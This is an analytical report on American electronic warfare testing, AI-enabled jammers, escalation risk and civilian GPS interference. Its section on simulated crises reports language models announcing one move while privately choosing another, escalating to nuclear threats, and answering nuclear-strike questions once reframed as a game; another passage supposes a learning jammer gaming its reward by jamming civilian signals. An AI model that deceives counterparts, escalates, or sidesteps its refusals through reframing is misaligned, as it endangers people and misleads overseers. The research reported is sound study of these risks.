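Most of the large American electronic warfare programmes stayed under DOT&E's oversight. Its report for 2025 has chapters on the Growler, the Growler's Mid-Band jamming pod, the EA-37B jamming aircraft, the Navy's shipboard systems and the Army's TLS BCT. Three other programmes appear to have dropped off the oversight list, and none has its own chapter.

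Two of these were Army projects that were ending, so DOT&E had no reason to keep overseeing them. The Army effectively scrapped a jamming pod for large drones and a truck-mounted system called TLS-EAB in the summer of 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Army will seek new airborne jammer, lightweight ground EW in 2026* (2025). The project manager said the truck system had become very expensive and had run into problems.

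The Integrated Viper Electronic Warfare Suite (IVEWS) is a radar warning receiver and jammer that protects F-16 fighters. In *FY 2027 Budget sets out IVEWS Retrofit Plan for F-16 Aircraft*, Scott (2026) reports that the Air Force plans to install it on 206 aircraft and is requesting $438 million to buy 48 sets in fiscal year 2027. The design allows for later additions, including "adaptive/cognitive processing".

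An aircraft could therefore enter service with a conventional jammer and receive learning software years later as an update, without DOT&E reviewing the tests. The programme seems to have lost a reviewer outside the Air Force, which is buying the system. The Air Force has announced no date for a learning software update and is still testing the system. Two F-16s flew more than 100 hours with IVEWS over seven months, and in April 2026 Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, received another $30.6 million for software and flight test versions.

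Northrop Grumman developed IVEWS through the middle tier of acquisition, a shortened procedure for prototypes and rapid fielding. DOT&E received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. The law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee them. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use the procedure to avoid operational tests.

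Before the cuts, the services were already fielding some electronic warfare equipment without waiting for final test results. According to DOT&E's *Terrestrial Layer System Brigade Combat Team (TLS BCT)*, the Army's portable Manpack jammer entered rapid fielding in April 2024, a month before DOT&E published its classified report on the demonstration. The Army may have seen the findings in draft. Later that year, the Navy released new Growler software before completing the operational tests.

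### The case for faster deployment

Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work at DOT&E, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. GAO agrees that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote in the 2025 report that DOT&E would work to merge tests that manufacturers, developers and operational testers used to run separately. Sharing one flight among all three groups can save time without losing information.

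Late equipment also costs lives. Suppose an enemy shoots down an aircraft with an old jammer on 2% of missions. A new jammer reduces this to 1% if it works but raises it to 3% if it has a hidden fault, and the chance of a fault is 20%. With the untested jammer, the expected loss rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

Using the untested jammer is better than keeping the old one. If the air force flies 1,000 missions with the old jammer while testers look for a fault, it loses about six more aircraft than it would with the untested one. If the chance of a fault were above 50%, however, the untested jammer would be worse.

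In peacetime, no aircraft are lost because of the same delay, and engineers can repair the fault before the first combat mission. Much of Hegseth's argument therefore depends on his instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The United States attacked Iran seven weeks later, so it was at war for part of 2026. But most of the systems the memorandum covers were not about to enter combat.

Testing does not always slow a programme down. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes an earlier audit in which GAO recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. A fault in a jammer's receiver is much cheaper to fix in a prototype than in 200 aircraft. By August 2026, the Pentagon had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth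 Warren (2026).

### Has deployment become faster or less careful?

There is little evidence so far that American weapons are reaching troops sooner. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that even middle-tier programmes faced delays in development and fielding. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's Slow, Costly Weapons Status Quo* quotes a later GAO finding of "a status quo of slow, linear development approaches". Hegseth announced his wider procurement reform only in November 2025, so it may need more time to show results.

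IVEWS shows that even a rapid programme can take years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northrop Ready to Start Production on New F-16 EW Suite* reported in 2025 that Northrop Grumman had won the work four years earlier and wanted the system in combat in the Middle East as quickly as possible. The Air Force plans the first production installations for fiscal year 2028.

The public figures on test quality also show no clear decline. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged 16 of 26 test campaigns adequate, 6 partly adequate and 4 inadequate, a split similar to that of the previous nine years. Some of the weaker cases lacked testing before early fielding. But the fiscal year ended four months after the cuts, and the services had planned most of these tests long before. Any effects of the cuts or of the January memorandum would mostly appear in later reports.

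Of the 11 weapon systems DOT&E could assess, it rated 4 (36%) as operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, the drop could easily be chance. If the true rate were still 53% and the results were independent, 4 or fewer of 11 systems would be rated effective about one year in five. Most of these systems had also been in development for years, so their faults are weak evidence about decisions made in 2025.

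These figures may become harder for outsiders to track. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to its annual reports from its website. The department called this a security measure, although POGO found in mid-August that anyone who knew the addresses could still access the files online.

### Did competition cause the cuts?

Hegseth ordered the staff cuts in May 2025, more than seven months before his AI memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have caused them. Breaking Defense quotes the order's reasons, which are mostly savings, efficiency and less bureaucracy, and none of those quoted refers to a rival's progress. The letter from members of Congress adds that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

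Speed played some part in the decision. Hegseth wrote that the redundant functions affected the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". In November 2025 he went further, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was openly willing to accept less certainty about new weapons to get them sooner.

The cuts at DOT&E look more like a general effort to shrink the office than a plan to rush the weapons most relevant to China. By January 2026, the office had back 9 of its 10 cyber posts and 9 of its 14 posts for space and strategic warfare, two fields in which the United States competes closely with China. Land warfare had only 5 of its 19 posts. Officials may have restored oversight where they thought it mattered most, whereas a simple race to the bottom would have left the least oversight in the fields where competition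 is closest.

The January memorandum is better evidence that competition affects policy, because in it Hegseth cites the race as his reason for accepting more risk. But it does not show that anyone cancelled a particular test because of China, and an official who already disliked testing rules could also use the race as a convenient argument. The Barrier Removal Board's records would be stronger evidence than any speech if they listed each waived requirement and the reason for waiving it.

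Competition is probably one of several causes of looser American testing, and it seems to have become more important in 2026. The public record does not show how much testing would have loosened without it.

### Setting a limit on acceptable risk

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) criticised this use of the arms race before Hegseth wrote his memorandum. It argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed race with China to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry.

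Khlaaf and Myers West's main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the formal study of technological risk. Starr wanted societies to decide on a risk threshold, a level of danger above which someone must act. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. They point out that he did this work during a real nuclear arms race. The US military standard MIL-STD-882 also defines acceptable levels of risk for military systems.

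But Starr's figure was for civilian power stations, so it does not show that weapons programmes were equally careful during the Cold War. Commanders in war accept risks to soldiers that no regulator would accept for people living near a reactor.

The argument about thresholds is stronger. Hegseth told his department to tolerate imperfect alignment but did not say how imperfect a system could be. A tester who finds that a jammer misidentifies one friendly radio in 200 needs to know whether that is good enough. Without a limit, the answer will tend to depend on how urgently someone wants the jammer.

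Khlaaf and Myers West mostly discuss foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A signal classifier has a narrower task, so its errors are easier to count. Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that unreliable AI could leave the United States weaker against China, because an enemy can exploit faults in the AI. This concern applies directly to electronic warfare, where Chinese researchers have already designed jamming signals that fool neural networks in simulation.

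### China and Russia

Chinese military writers do not treat AI as ready to use everywhere. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. The Chinese military wants AI to connect its sensors, weapons and units more closely, but many of its decision-makers are starting to recognise that this will be difficult and could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. For example, a force that depends on constant data links gives an enemy more to jam.

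Researchers at CSET have also found Chinese military writers expressing doubts about the reliability of AI. These doubts could lead to careful testing, but the writers could also be raising them to get research money, and an officer who publishes a warning may have no say over when a jammer enters service. The small, short projects in CSET's procurement research do not suggest a rush to deploy, but the research does not show how thoroughly anyone tests the results.

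Neither body of work shows whether China tests its jammers less than the United States does. An American official who cut tests to keep up with China would be assuming that China skips tests, which the public evidence does not establish. Chinese officials, meanwhile, can read Hegseth's own statement that the United States intends to take more risks.

Even less is public about Russian testing. Russian engineers change their equipment so often in Ukraine that the front partly serves as a test range. One case suggests that frequent changes do not always lead to rapid deployment. Russia did not widely deploy its Starlink jammer, the Volna Kupol Garant, until 2026, two years after first trying to suppress the service. Russia may have held the jammer back because it did not work well enough, but cost or production problems could also explain the delay.

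### Why learning jammers are hard to test

A test result applies to the version of the software that testers examined. A conventional jammer's software stays the same until engineers update it, but a jammer that learns during missions may respond differently a month after approval, even if nobody has edited its code, because the numbers that determine its choices have changed.

To be 95% confident that a jammer fails in fewer than 1% of encounters with a certain radar, testers need about 300 independent encounters in a row without a failure. A jammer that failed 1% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of succeeding in 299 consecutive encounters. If the jammer changes its behaviour after the test, those results no longer prove how it will perform. Testers would also need a separate series of encounters for other radars, and possibly for different terrain.

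Even a jammer that does not learn takes a long time to test. DOT&E's *EA-37B Compass Call Rehost* reports that the Air Force spent 25 weeks testing the new jamming aircraft on the ground and in a chamber that absorbs radio waves, then 40 weeks testing it in flight. Most of the testing was against less advanced threats, because the department lacks ranges, laboratories and simulations that reproduce modern threats well enough. DOT&E considered the tests adequate only "at a baseline level".

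The shortage extends well beyond one aircraft. Testers of recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. DOT&E wants more transmitters that can imitate enemy radars and jammers, including transmitters that engineers can quickly reprogram. It also warns that rivals are developing weapons faster than the department can build and validate detailed models of them.

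Testing a learning jammer requires a more realistic imitation of the enemy's radar than testing a conventional one does. For a fixed response, playing a recording of the radar and measuring the jamming may be enough. A learning jammer adjusts its signal to the radar's reactions, so the imitation has to react as the enemy's crew and software would. If it doesn't, the jammer may learn to defeat the test equipment and then fail against the real radar. Engineers have the same problem with simulated opponents, but a good score on a military range may lead directly to approval.

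Secrecy makes realistic tests even harder. The enemy hides its wartime signals, and testers have reason to hide their jammer's best responses, which a foreign ship or satellite might record during an open-air test. They can use a closed chamber or a simulation instead, but these leave out some of the conditions the jammer will meet in flight.

One way around the problem is to train the software before testing and then freeze its behaviour. A research project under DOT&E's own aircraft survivability programme could work this way. It uses reinforcement learning to decide which of several heat-seeking missiles a laser jammer should target first. In simulations, the trained program improved the aircraft's chances of survival by jamming the most dangerous missile first, while a simple rule often failed to jam them all. The project also took only days to produce jamming patterns that work against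 several missiles, whereas specialists had taken years to develop patterns for individual ones. Testers can examine a finished pattern or a frozen program like any other equipment, but neither can learn from a missile it encounters for the first time.

Engineers could also let a jammer keep learning within fixed limits, such as a maximum power and a list of protected frequencies. Testers could check these limits once, but the check would not guarantee that the jamming works.

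Because some uncertainty remains, systems also need checks after deployment. DOT&E plans to work with manufacturers to build diagnostics into military software so that faults show up early. In a learning jammer, these could record each change in behaviour and send it to testers after the mission. Judging whether a change had made the jammer better or worse would take the kind of electronic warfare expertise that DOT&E's staff told GAO they lacked.

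## Escalation and civilian harm: crisis games and interference records

A jammer with a fault that testers missed could block its own side's radios, the signals a nuclear power uses to tell whether it is under attack, or the signals an airliner uses to find a runway. There is no publicly known case of jamming starting or widening a war by mistake, so researchers study that danger mostly through argument and crisis games. The evidence on civilian harm is much better because air traffic services and ship-tracking companies count interference as it happens.

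### How jamming could widen a war

Nuclear powers watch for missile launches with heat-sensing satellites and large ground radars, and send orders to their forces through other satellites, transmitters and aircraft. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes some of these systems as entangled with non-nuclear weapons, because they also support conventional operations or are vulnerable to conventional attack. The Nautilus Institute's *For Better or for Worse* adds that satellites that warn of nuclear missiles may also be able to track long-range hypersonic gliders. An enemy in a conventional war would then have more reason to attack them.

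Suppose one country jams the link from such a satellite to protect its gliders. The other country loses part of its nuclear warning at the same moment, and its leaders may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Even if they guess the real reason, they may fear losing the rest of their warning system and feel pressure to act before that happens. This argument was developed mainly for physical strikes, which are more severe than jamming. A radio jammer can block the link that carries a satellite's data but cannot blind its heat sensor, so partial loss of warning seems much more likely than total loss.

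Operators also have to decide whether a lost signal means an attack or a fault. In a hypothetical case, a link fails from ordinary faults on one day in a hundred, and any real attack would begin by jamming it. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, a dead link means an attack about 0.1% of the time. In a crisis, when the daily chance of an attack is 1%, a dead link means an attack about half the time. If routine interference raised the rate of harmless failures to one day in ten, the crisis figure would fall to about 9%. Frequent jamming therefore makes each lost signal less alarming, which also makes a real attack easier to miss.

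Judging such a signal takes time. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), early-warning systems already rely heavily on automation to alert operators, and some automated functions have contributed to near-accidents. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided within minutes that the alarm was false.

Cognitive EW could leave less time for such decisions. An analysis from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists automated cyber and electronic warfare among systems that run at machine speed without a human in the loop. It also raises Scharre's concern that one side's automation will force the other to follow. For example, an aircraft's jammer might try a new signal on an unfamiliar radar, and the radar's software might switch to a reserve mode in response. The aircraft's software could then misclassify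 that mode as missile guidance and start jamming every radar nearby, all within a few seconds.

On its own, this exchange produces only more jamming, but it becomes much more dangerous if either side has connected the software to missiles. Even without autonomous weapons, a commander who sees a dozen radars fail at once may conclude that an air raid has begun and order an attack.

### RAND's game with automated forces

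RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) about a crisis over East Asia, in which the players fought with large numbers of AI-equipped systems. On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions but left most of the fighting to machines. China let machines make more of the decisions but had more people aboard its ships and submarines.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, the United States first used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI command system, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China began submarine warfare, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned submarine-hunting aircraft. In response, the United States and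 Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but misunderstanding seems to explain the sequence of moves better than speed does. The American side could not interpret a blockade planned by a machine, and China may have assumed that sinking unmanned craft was low-risk. None of the moves was an electronic attack, though the opening cyberattack came closest because it cut a ship off from its software, as jamming might.

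*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, gives less reason for alarm. In its crisis games in early 2023, the organisers randomly varied how advanced the rival's AI was, and this did not change how much escalation risk the players perceived. However, players can miss a real danger. The players in these games also chose to target the rival's battle networks, which link sensors, commanders and weapons. Jamming would be an obvious way to do that in a real crisis.

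### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now repeat crisis games many times by having language models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between rival nuclear powers, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

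One rule in Payne's game resembles a problem in electronic warfare. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. This happened to GPT-5.2 in two games that ended in all-out nuclear war. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these attacks as deliberate, which contradicts the main text.

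A state whose jammer blocked the wrong satellite would be in a similar position, because it would know about the mistake but its rival would not. However, GPT-5.2's choices were already extreme before the accidents. Another difference is that the opponent in the game sees every action, while a victim of jamming may not know that anyone has acted.

Time pressure also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The deadlines were also final turns, which is very different from having a few seconds to work out why a radar has failed.

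A response in War on the Rocks suggests that a game's objectives, rather than the models' own tendencies, may cause the escalation. Its writers gave the models no specified goals and let them describe their moves freely, but they ran only a few games and could not tell which change mattered. Wording also matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine made the decision when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game.

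Studies comparing language models with people have produced conflicting results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the AI team was more cautious than the human team. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team but backed down against the human team, which had told China it considered the Chinese attack on an American satellite an act of war. One game against each team is too few to show that firmness works, but the result shows that a cautious player does not always prevent a war.

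These experiments are a long way from electronic warfare. A jammer's software chooses frequencies and waveforms, not whether to threaten a nuclear strike. The results are more relevant to AI that might advise a government after a signal has disappeared.

### Jamming as a step short of force

Jamming might also help leaders avoid a war. A government under pressure to respond to a provocation can jam a radar or satellite link for an hour and then stop, without destroying anything or directly killing anyone. If it bombed the radar instead, it could not undo the damage, and the rival government would have to explain the deaths to its public.

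The most relevant exercise took place in January 2026 at the Mitchell Institute, an American research group on air and space power. More than 50 experts, divided into four regional teams, judged a series of increasingly serious events (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, *Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict*, 2026). In one event, GPS jamming across Europe leads to a mid-air collision involving an American airliner.

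The participants thought that deaths would bring countries to the brink of conflict but would not amount to an act of war or require a military response in kind. They considered unintended deaths less provocative than deliberate killing, even on a large scale. The experts judged a set of fatal events together, including an Iranian missile attack on American forces, so it is unclear how they would have rated the collision alone. They probably would not have considered an accidental collision worse than a deliberate missile attack.

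The experts also saw the ability to respond in kind as essential to controlling escalation, which supports keeping jammers available. But they were reacting to written events, with no opposing team to retaliate. The Mitchell Institute also has its own position. Defense One's *Space Force must prepare for all-out warfare, think tank says* (2026) notes that the institute has repeatedly urged the US Space Force to adopt more aggressive strategies and that its researchers have argued for putting troops on the moon.

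A weakness in the case for jamming is that only the attacker knows when the jamming will stop. The victim may reasonably assume that a link lost once will fail again when the link is needed most. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a warning system jammed for that long may recover too late.

According to CNA (2025), an American military research organisation, reversible attacks such as jamming may be harder to deter because they are cheap and less likely to escalate. Participants in the Mitchell workshop worried that frequent interference had already made the United States too tolerant of hostile acts. Governments could announce clear limits, but Galbreath and colleagues warn that an adversary might then operate just below them.

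The Baltic region is the best real-world test so far. Suspected Russian jamming has affected several NATO countries for years, and none has responded with force. This is fairly strong evidence that governments tolerate interference with civilian navigation, but little can be inferred from it about how they would react to losing a nuclear warning link.

### Aircraft in the Baltic region

Latvia's air traffic service registered 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026). It registered another 510 in the first five months of 2026, 4.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The annual number of cases may have levelled off at almost fifty times the 2022 figure.

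Counts of affected flights are much higher, because one jammer can affect many aircraft. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* cites a report by the region's governments to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. According to the report, nearly 123,000 flights experienced interference between January and April 2025, about a thousand a day. In April, interference affected 27.4% of flights. Some of these flights may have lost their satellite position only briefly, so the figures measure exposure to interference more than danger to aircraft.

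Aircraft at cruising altitude are exposed because radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. The usual estimate of how far a transmitter can reach is

distance in km ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the transmitter and the receiver in metres. A jammer on a 50-metre mast could reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 440 km away, if it had enough power. Once the airliner had descended to 300 metres, the limit would be about 100 km. Tallinn Airport is roughly 200 km from the Russian border. This fits the explanation that an Estonian air traffic controller gives in ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*: the interference does not reach the airport because it stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth.

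Finland is more exposed, and the interference there extends to Helsinki's main airport. But according to ERR News, a Finnish aviation official told the broadcaster Yle that it had not created dangerous situations in the air, and Estonian officials also said flying was still safe. Latvia's civil aviation agency gives a similar assurance, because airliners can navigate by other means. These officials have some interest in reassuring passengers, but they also have access to the incident reports. The interference still adds to the work of controllers, who must help crews that have lost their satellite position.

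Katola (2026) reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* that interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio. The aircraft had to climb again and landed from a different direction, still on time. A Danish naval officer attributed the jamming over Stockholm that month mostly to Russia, while an analyst thought it came from a ship with its tracker switched off. Both could be right, since the ship might have been working for Russia, but a government considering a response would want to know whether it was.

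Some well-known incidents are less certain than the statistics. TRT World reported that suspected Russian jamming forced European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's plane to circle over Bulgaria for nearly an hour in 2025. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 disputed this, finding that the flight took about nine minutes longer than scheduled and that the aircraft reported good GPS quality throughout.

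### Ships in the Gulf and the Black Sea

Ships use satellite navigation to find their position and broadcast it to others through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a false position can also mislead nearby crews. In one of the first well-known cases, in June 2017, receivers on about 20 ships in the Black Sea near the Russian port of Novorossiysk showed the ships at an airport.

The problem is much larger in the Gulf, where more than 1,000 ships had been affected by the end of April 2026. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* describes tracking maps that showed some of them moving in straight lines across land. Jacobs reports in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* that hundreds of others appeared in near-perfect circles.

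Some of the interference probably came from countries other than Iran. Analysts told The Insider that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might be jamming, which could protect them from satellite-guided weapons. Jacobs says American forces were probably shielding their bases and ships in a similar way. If so, countries that depend on merchant shipping are causing some of the danger to it.

An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). That number is too high to count only ships passing through the strait, so it probably includes ships at anchor and elsewhere in the Gulf. *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, a British office that issues warnings to merchant ships, implies only about 21 transits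 a day between early June and early July. UKMTO relies on AIS, so it misses ships that switch off their transmitters, but it is unlikely to miss more than nine in ten.

The National also reports that 98% of recorded GPS jamming worldwide happens in the Gulf, but does not explain how it was counted. The figure is hard to reconcile with the Baltic flight data unless it covers only ships. Britain's coastguard agency has advised shipping companies to make sure they can operate without GPS, and crews are practising with paper charts again. Finland's border guard has given similar advice to ships in the Gulf of Finland.

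### Accidents linked to interference

Interference has rarely been proved the main cause of an accident. Maritime analysts blamed false GPS positions when the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, in May 2025. The following month, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy interference. The Emirati government's first account blamed a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships. False positions might have contributed to it, but the account does not establish this.

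The deadliest known case involving jamming is Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which crashed in Kazakhstan in December 2024, killing 38 people. The crew lost GPS near Grozny in southern Russia, and Russian air defence fire then damaged the aircraft. Jamming made the flight harder, but the damage is a much better explanation for the crash.

Physical attacks are also the more immediate danger to ships in the Gulf. By 7 August 2026, UKMTO had counted 74 incidents that year related to the conflict between Iran and the United States. If a ship collides with another while sailing without lights, changing course to avoid a missile and lacking reliable GPS, investigators may be unable to say which of these caused the collision.

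### What adaptive jammers could change

Most of this interference, like the jamming of Excalibur shells, needs no AI, because GPS frequencies are public. In ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, the Estonian researcher Ivo Müürsepp describes what is reportedly a network of small Russian jammers, some on mobile phone masts, each covering a radius of about 25 km. They are mainly meant to protect Russian sites from drones. A programmable radio can also jam GPS over a few hundred metres.

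Adaptive jamming would not automatically spare civilians. Many drones and airliners use the same GPS signals, so a jammer cannot block those signals for a drone without also blocking them for an airliner beside it. But it could aim a narrower beam or transmit only when a drone is approaching. If drones came for one hour a day, transmitting only then would cut jamming time by 96% compared with constant jamming. Software with fixed rules could do most of this, though machine learning might help recognise the drones.

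A jammer that learns could also make the problem worse. Airliners remain safe largely because their crews have alternatives to GPS. Drones have them too, so a program rewarded for stopping drones might learn to jam other navigation signals or phone networks that civilians also use. A list of protected frequencies would prevent this only if it covered those signals and networks.

Spoofing may be a greater concern than jamming. Crude spoofing is easy to recognise when a screen shows hundreds of ships in a circle or a tanker on land. An adaptive spoofer that tracked a single ship could shift the ship's apparent position by a few metres at a time, in line with its real speed and course. The crew might notice only when the radar or water depth no longer matched the chart. This would take much more precise equipment than the interference in the Gulf appears to involve.

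Adaptive jammers might also be harder to trace. Jacobs describes how researchers have located jammers by measuring their effects on phones carried by drones and on radar satellite images. A network that transmitted in short bursts and switched between sites would give them less to measure. After a collision, a government might have to decide how to respond before it knew whose jammer was responsible or whether anyone had meant to interfere with the ship.
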